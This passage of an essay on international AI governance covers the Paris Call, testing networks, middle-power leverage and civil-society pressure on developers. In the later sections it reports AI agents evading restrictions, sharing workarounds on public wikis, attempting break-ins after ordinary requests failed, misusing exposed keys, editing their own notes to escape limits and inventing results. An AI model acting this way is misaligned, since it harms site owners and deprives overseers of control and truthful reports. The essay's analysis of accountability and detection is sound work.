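| Shutdown | Developers "commit to implement" ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations "within their control" |
| Disclosure | Developers "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline or required level of detail |
| Alerts | All are "committed to" sharing information and early warning | They "recognize the value" of "exploring whether" a new mechanism would help |
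| Whistleblowers | Governments "commit to offer" confidential channels | Covers concerns about systemic risks "on reasonable grounds" |
| Harm across borders | | Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible |
| Open-weight models | | Developers "acknowledge the risk" of people removing safeguards |

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful to affected states. It covers unreleased models, whereas lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act does, and Canada's bill probably does not. But a developer has to notice a problem before it can stop a model, and OpenAI took weeks to notice the problem in the Medicare case. The promise also cannot cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

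The signatories also "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. If a developer's home state has set none, the promise adds nothing there. The text does not specify whose authorities count. Australia could therefore argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have already agreed to follow the standards it plans to set, though the companies could reply that they meant the authorities in their home country.

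The signatories include "precursor signals of serious harm" among the information worth sharing. This would cover near misses, which companies may not have to report under the EU's rules. But the declaration only recognises the value of sharing such information. It does not set a deadline, name a contact point or specify whether the information should go between companies, between governments or from one to the other.

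The passage on cross-border harm is even weaker. Governments recognise that the law should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies "legal certainty". That certainty could come from a law that made developers compensate every foreign victim or from one that capped their liability at a low figure.

The published versions also differ by one word. The French and Dutch texts list verification among the areas where the signatories urgently want results, but the Canadian text does not. No version explains how anyone would verify the promises.

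### The network that is supposed to compare the tests

The Paris Call relies partly on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for shared testing. Governments launched it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, and renamed it in December 2025. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eight of the ten are listed on at least one of the two declarations. The United States belongs to the network but signed neither declaration, and China is not a founding member.

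Members run the same tests on the same model and compare their results. Their first joint exercise, in 2024, used an open-weight model from Meta and found that small differences in method, or in how an institute ran the model, could change the results. The modelling centres for acid rain checked each other's work in a similar way. If institutes in Singapore and Britain get the same result, a developer or its home government will find that result harder to dismiss.

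The network cannot require a developer to hand over a model, so its members need the developer's agreement to test one before release. Without that agreement, they can test only models that anyone can buy or download. Some institutes have much more expertise and better access than others, and British officials cannot simply pass on what a company has shown them in confidence. For a country without an institute, the promise to publish findings in a standard format may be more useful than the network. But the signatories can withhold whatever they consider sensitive, which may include the most worrying results.

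### Criticism and follow-up

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks force. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so a developer could disclose that a model is dangerous and release it anyway without breaking its promises. The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In 2025, CeSIA helped organise a campaign for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviours they would prohibit.

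Like the Paris Call, the 1979 convention on air pollution began without binding commitments. Governments added binding cuts later, but the convention had a monitoring programme from the start, which the Paris Call lacks. If the Paris Call's signatories published each year which models they had tested, which incidents they had shared and which companies had refused access, outsiders could at least see who was keeping the promises.

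Little has followed so far. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the two countries issued on 12 November, covers security, international governance, defence and computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement when his country leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The two declarations could leave out the United States and China, but both belong to the G20, so he would have to persuade them. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical cooperation but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

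### What middle powers could withhold

The governments that signed could press developers harder if they were willing to deny them something, most obviously customers. Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that middle powers pool their resources, adopt the same rules for buying AI and bargain with companies together.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer 10, and losing any one country's customers would cost it 3. No country could secure the safeguard alone, but four acting together could threaten a loss of 12. If one dropped out, the threatened loss would fall to 9, and the developer would do better to refuse. The developer could therefore offer one country a data centre or early access to a new model, as long as the offer cost it less than 10, and hope that the other three gave up. If six countries acted together, two could drop out and the remaining four could still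 threaten a loss of 12.

The United Arab Emirates shows how such an offer might work. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres. According to Chatham House, the country gained investment and access to advanced models in return for depending on American technology. It also signed the September call. A joint ban on American models would put that arrangement at risk, so the other signatories could not count on Emirati support. The EU has less of this problem because one law binds all 27 members.

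Some middle powers also make things that AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both declarations. But ASML sells its machines to chipmakers, so withholding them would first hurt factories in Taiwan and South Korea. It would slow future chip production, but the chips already in American data centres would keep running. The United States could retaliate long before its developers ran short of chips.

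Middle powers could also gain influence without threats, by testing AI systems. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims about AI, which creates a role for countries that both find credible. Tran calls them *technological swing states* and gives South Korea, Singapore and India as examples. They could certify models, audit companies and translate between different rules. This influence would last only as long as both the United States and China wanted a broker. A developer that disliked an auditor's findings could stop cooperating unless a law or a large customer required the audit.

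*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, combines several of these ideas. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country had suitable laws and enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them chips and other things needed to develop AI. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which an international body audits how well governments supervise their airlines and other countries can restrict flights from places that fail.

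Certification would make a threat more believable because officials would have to act once a country failed it. It would also leave enforcement against companies to their home governments. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined.

But the United States, a leading producer of those chemicals, supported that treaty. If the United States refused certification for AI, other members would have to ban the products they most wanted. Checking imports would also be difficult once most software and many machines contained some AI. The scheme looks better suited to stopping a small country from becoming a haven for careless developers than to forcing the United States to change its policy. The institution in the September call would lack even an import ban, since the leaders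 did not mention trade.

### Leicht's case against pressure

Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that middle powers should stop trying to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He wrote it before the two declarations and addresses AI safety advocates in particular. His first claim is that the pressure does not work. If the EU's rules became a real burden, he expects developers to ask the American government for help and the EU to back down. He also thinks the UN has no power over a question when a major power objects.

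He accepts that foreign rules have sometimes changed American companies' conduct, as EU data protection law did. He thinks this worked because mid-level officials negotiated the details while few politicians were paying attention. AI is now a prominent issue, and the American government watches closely for foreign attempts to regulate its companies. He doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome such attempts either.

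Leicht also claims that the pressure does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as European, which hinders people who want such rules in the United States. Advocates in middle powers lose credibility at home when they ask their government to use its limited influence on a global cause. He thinks advocates should work on what a middle power can control, such as defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on protecting its economy if AI moves income from local workers to American companies.

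Leicht is especially critical of a plan by Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group. He says it would have middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to win safety concessions from the United States. He considers the plan honest about how much force would be necessary, but thinks any country in the coalition would gain a lot by deserting the others.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that countries with weaker models would lose business to competitors and struggle to defend themselves against attackers with better ones. He also thinks middle powers cannot build frontier models themselves, so they depend on suppliers who might raise prices, ration computing power or cut them off. To reduce these risks, he recommends long-term contracts with several suppliers, some domestic data centres and a less advanced developer such as Mistral as a fallback.

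Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but says that using it to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal". He wants middle powers to use their strengths and negotiate jointly for better access. So his disagreement with people who favour pressure is partly about what to ask for. A country that uses its leverage to demand safer testing may have less left to demand a reliable supply.

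### The week Washington cut off access

The danger of dependence became much more concrete in June 2026, when the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline on 12 June to comply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The company thought the security concern did not justify the order. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counts two American interventions within about five weeks that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models.

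G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", though he was glad that American officials recognised that the models could be dangerous. He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

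The episode supports Leicht in one respect. Governments that wanted stricter control of frontier AI asked the United States to share it more widely when they lost access. They had good reasons, since a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital or a power company fix them. But a government that has just asked for access to a model is in a weak position to threaten to ban it. The United States could also offer trusted status to countries that dropped their demands on safety.

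However, it also weakens the idea that a country can protect its access by not making demands, because the order applied to all foreigners, including citizens of countries that had asked nothing of Anthropic. The order also exposed a financial cost to the United States. Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could switch it off at any moment. If enough customers move to Mistral or to Chinese open-weight models, American developers lose income that helps fund their research. Foreign customers therefore have some bargaining power, but it grows only as fast as the alternatives improve.

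### Replies to Leicht

Events since Leicht wrote have confirmed parts of his argument. Trump rejected global control of AI within a day of the September call. But his government had just proposed to China a channel for AI incidents, and Bessent attended the Paris meeting. The administration seems willing to discuss AI safety abroad when it sees an American interest, which gives middle powers some reason to keep producing evidence of the danger.

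Several American developers have asked for international rules, although Leicht also treats them as likely allies of their government against foreign ones. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called at the G7 meeting for a forum to set globally accepted standards for testing, and told the leaders not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A company takes on no burden by asking for rules that have not been written, so these speeches are weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic would react to a burdensome rule. But they make it harder for either company to claim that international standards are unreasonable in principle.

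Better defences at home, which Leicht prefers, would have helped in some of the cases so far. Australia could have kept OpenAI's agent out by properly securing its Medicare portal, and it needed nobody's permission to do so. But defences are less useful against an accident that a country cannot prepare for, such as one in which a future system escapes control and is better at finding weaknesses than the country's defenders.

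Leicht's point about scarce staff and money applies well to small non-profit groups, but less to governments, where the foreign ministry can negotiate over testing while another department improves cyber defences. Governments face a harder conflict over leverage, because they can trade the same concession only once. A government could avoid some of this conflict by asking for test results along with access, since a customer who wants to rely on a model has an ordinary commercial reason to know how it behaves.

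American companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House, first in July 2023 and again in September 2026. The 2023 commitments resemble the Paris Call. Seven companies, including Google and Meta, promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks and report what their models could and could not do. Both sets of promises were voluntary, but the companies made the 2023 ones to a government that could follow up with an order. In June 2026 a single American directive took two of Anthropic's models offline, and none of the governments that signed in Paris could do that to a model inside an American laboratory.

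## Civil society groups expose and grade developers abroad

Campaign groups can publish their findings, hold companies to their promises and give evidence to governments that have more power, though they cannot themselves order a developer to take a model offline or bar it from a market. They have put pressure on AI developers through report cards, an open letter and investigations of public websites. Chinese and Western scientists have also met to draft joint demands.

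### How a campaign gains force abroad

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named the usual route the *boomerang pattern* in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). When a government ignores its own citizens, they take their evidence to allies abroad, who persuade another government or an international body to press the first government.

One example is Argentina, where a military government took power in 1976 and abducted and killed thousands of people. Relatives and local activists passed information to groups such as Amnesty International. The United States cut military aid and held up an export loan until the junta agreed in 1978 to let human rights investigators visit. Disappearances fell, but by then the army had crushed most of its armed opponents, so foreign pressure may not have been the only reason.

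American campaigners who failed to get a testing law through Congress could take their evidence to the European Commission, which can fine developers. They could also take it to investors or large customers, who can act without proving a case in court, as Singapore's supermarkets did over the haze. The British government may listen to British campaigners, but it has little authority over an American company.

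Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns do best when identifiable people suffer physical harm and a short chain of events links the harm to whoever is responsible. The target must also want something that the campaigners' allies can withhold. The chain is short for a break-in by one company's agents, but not for the risk of human extinction.

A company that changes its conduct after a campaign may have done so for another reason, such as an existing plan or a new law. If companies that nobody criticised made the same change at the same time, the campaign probably wasn't the cause.

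### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, grades leading AI companies twice a year. It says the grades are meant to create "reputational pressure" that offsets the competitive reasons for neglecting safety (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collects public documents and sends each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know best, deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the grades to a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, averages them within each area, and then averages the six areas.

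| Company | Home country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Answered the latest survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US (offices in London) | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | US | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | US | D | F | 0.65 | No |
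| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The lowest grades are for *existential safety*, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst possible grades in this area in the winter edition. All three received an F the following summer.

Some companies ignored the survey, including xAI, which had answered earlier ones. Mistral said the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, as do the three Chinese companies.

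California's new law explains the new safety frameworks better than the grades do. The clearest improvement was at Meta, which published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks, and the law requires all five companies to have one. The three Chinese companies had received poor grades the previous winter too, and they still had no published framework.

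The grades did not stop companies from weakening their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic still ranked first in the grades. When the leading companies all weaken their commitments together, a customer comparing them sees much the same ranking as before.

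### Do graders reward paperwork?

A company can publish an impressive framework and still run careless tests. The summer index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, mainly for its broad range of tests and use of outside testers. While the experts were grading, OpenAI agents were using a German wiki to share ways round their restrictions. Two days after the institute published the grade on 7 July 2026, other OpenAI agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

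The institute accepts part of this criticism. It cannot verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices private. Two of its indicators come close to measuring cooperation with the institute itself: whether a company answered the survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

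Besides paperwork, the index includes results from safety benchmarks, and its latest edition added an indicator for how companies respond to serious incidents. The break-in doesn't show that lower-ranked companies are safer, because a developer that tests and discloses more will have more known failures than one that does neither.

Outsiders can also quote published promises when a company breaks them. Keck and Sikkink call this *accountability politics*, which depends on written commitments.

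### British parliamentarians write to Google

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to assess their models for severe risks before deployment, to be open about how they did it, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played. On 25 March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. It called this version experimental.

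Fortune (2025) pointed out the missing report on 9 April and said Google would not answer questions about whether American or British government evaluators had received the model. Google published a report a week later, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, but the report did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them.

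PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, then organised a protest in Britain. Its volunteers emailed their members of parliament and asked them to sign a letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Sixty parliamentarians had signed by the time it appeared on 29 August, as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of failing to honour its Seoul commitments and made three requests:

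- treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so

Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also said that the institute had received the model only after its release. Testing at that stage can still find problems, but it cannot inform the decision to release. This disclosure was probably the letter's most useful result, because Google had refused in the spring to tell journalists whether the institute was involved.

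The parliamentarians could not enforce the promise. The Seoul text lets companies withhold sensitive details from the public if they share them with their home government, which for Google is the American government. Britain therefore could not claim those details under the text, even though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Google moved closer to meeting the third request later that year. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the UK institute early access, and it named three outside companies that had assessed the model. The letter may have helped, but Google had strong reasons to make the change without it. Since the letter, Google had signed the EU's code of practice, and California had passed a law that requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators.

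### Tracking agents across other people's websites

Developers control most of the evidence about their own tests, but in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents left traces on public websites, where anyone could look for them.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was finding more sites within hours of the first report on the German wiki in September. He gave his own AI agent the published data and had it search for the odd names and phrases that OpenAI's agents reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to the volunteer group Swarmchasers, which traced likely activity by OpenAI's agents to at least 14 websites.

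Other investigators matched identical strings of text across sites or looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. In all, six individuals or groups found that the agents had used more than ten undisclosed sites, including a school chemistry wiki (The Standard, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). OpenAI did not say how many sites there were, but said it was reviewing its agents' activity and had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

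Transluce, an American non-profit that studies AI behaviour, found separate evidence of agent activity on urlquery.net. The website opens web addresses on a user's behalf to check whether they are dangerous, and it publishes records of many of these checks. Agents had been using it to reach pages they could not open directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to break into three providers of public data: a university library in New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian health agency. None appears to have succeeded. The agents had ordinary research tasks and tried to break in only after normal requests had failed.

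The records did not show who owned the agents. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to OpenAI because the attempts shared targets, methods and timing with the agents on the German wiki, which OpenAI had already acknowledged. A large stream of similar requests also dropped sharply on the same day as the wiki activity did. The earliest good evidence dates from 6 March 2026, about two months before any publicly known incident, and weaker signs date from November 2025.

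A week later, the researchers published *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). They reported that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June, including one crude attempt to get past its filters. The department said its services were unaffected. The researchers found similar attempts against Canada's national archives but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

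This kind of detection works only when agents use services that keep public records, so volunteers cannot find an agent that communicates privately. It also came months late, so although it could expose the developer, it could not help a website defend itself at the time.

### What OpenAI did after the exposure

OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki because the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In the same statement, it accepted that it had to expand its disclosure practices.

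On 16 September, OpenAI published the rules it had promised in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six incidents. Any employee can now propose an incident for disclosure, but senior staff decide whether to publish it. In one of the six, an unreleased model altered the notes it kept for continuing its own work so it could ignore its normal limits. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes another, in which a model looked for other people's exposed access keys, used them without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find.

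The new rules are the best evidence in this section that exposure changed a developer's practice. OpenAI linked them to the wiki incident and delivered them within two weeks. California's law did not require this kind of public disclosure. OpenAI was not just following its competitors either, because The Indian Express found that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late (The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). But regulators in several countries were already questioning the company, and it might have written similar rules later without the researchers.

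It is less clear whether outside researchers prompted OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare breach. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that OpenAI sent the notice on 10 September. Transluce cannot have prompted it, because it published its findings only on 23 September. The wiki researchers might have, since they published six days before the notice. OpenAI's own explanation, that it was still checking the facts, fits the dates equally well.

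The exposure probably had more effect through governments. The European Commission's formal requests to OpenAI followed press reports of some incidents. This resembles the boomerang pattern, because researchers found the evidence and a foreign authority used it to demand answers that the researchers could not demand themselves.

### Scientists from China and the West

Public exposure works badly between rival countries, where each government can treat an accusation as propaganda. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety instead talk in private for a few days and then publish demands that they all support. Four scientists started the dialogues in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the United States. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)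 lists five meetings so far.

| Meeting | Main demand | Similar step by companies or governments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford, 2023 | Developers spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety | OpenAI reported in October 2026 that a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power went to making models behave as intended |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross | In May 2024, 16 companies in Seoul promised to define which risks they would find intolerable |
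| Venice, September 2024 | International preparations for AI emergencies | US–China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines and research on AI that is safe by design | Chinese government action plan on AI governance, July 2025 |
| London, 2026 | States work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | US–China talks that covered non-state actors, from May 2026 |

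*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* and *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* describe the Beijing and Venice meetings. Companies and governments took steps that resemble the scientists' proposals, but few of these resemblances suggest that the scientists were the cause. Anthropic had published a policy with danger thresholds in September 2023, before the first dialogue, so the companies in Seoul did not need the Beijing statement for the idea. The Chinese action plan came out at the same conference as the Shanghai statement, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, so officials must have drafted the plan earlier. The incident channel came two years after Venice, once powerful hacking models had alarmed both governments.

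Companies have also come close to the Beijing red lines. One of these lines rules out systems that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. By April 2026 Anthropic had built Mythos, which could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos but did not stop developing such models.

The dialogues' most plausible influence is on who advises the Chinese government. In February 2025 China launched a network of existing institutions as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its prominent figures include Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet who also attended the Beijing and Venice dialogues (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). But both men were influential before the dialogues began, and the network mainly represents China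 abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

A separate dialogue on AI in national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in 2019, has a stronger claim to influence. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits it with helping to prepare the official talks in Geneva in 2024. The achievement is modest because the Geneva talks did not continue, but unofficial meetings can give officials a vocabulary and contacts.

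### Foreign critics and companies with few critics at home

A government can dismiss a foreign campaign as interference. Leicht similarly warns that American opponents will label safety rules as European. The charge is weak against much of this work, because Transluce and the Future of Life Institute are based in the United States and criticise American companies. It fits PauseAI's letter better, but the British parliamentarians were asking Google to keep its own promise. Critics can also publish their data, as Transluce did with its records, so that sceptics can check the findings without trusting the people who made them.

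Chinese companies are much harder to pressure. The government censors public criticism, and since 2017 foreign non-profits have had to register with the police to operate in the country, so a Chinese equivalent of PauseAI could not run a mass email campaign to parliamentarians. A company that sells mainly in China can also easily ignore a poor grade from an American institute, and only one of the three Chinese companies answered the survey.

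Z.ai, the one that did, raised money on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so it has foreign investors to consider. But it had signed the Seoul commitments well before then, which suggests it was already more open than its competitors. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, listed its shares in the same week. Investors in both companies could ask for a published safety framework if they cared whether the companies had one.

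Outsiders can examine a Chinese company's open-weight models without its cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation that found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A volunteer post listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes models from MiniMax and Z.ai, as well as xAI's Grok, trying to bypass website restrictions during benchmark tests, without confirmed success. The developers may not have run those tests themselves, so the post is evidence of how the models behave, not of how the companies test them.

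Foreign businesses that build products on these models could use such results to choose a safer one or to demand a fix. Only the Chinese government could press Chinese companies on how they test unreleased models, because it can inspect them and order changes. Scientists such as Yao and Xue are better placed than any foreign campaign to urge it to do so, provided officials don't come to see the dialogues as foreign pressure.
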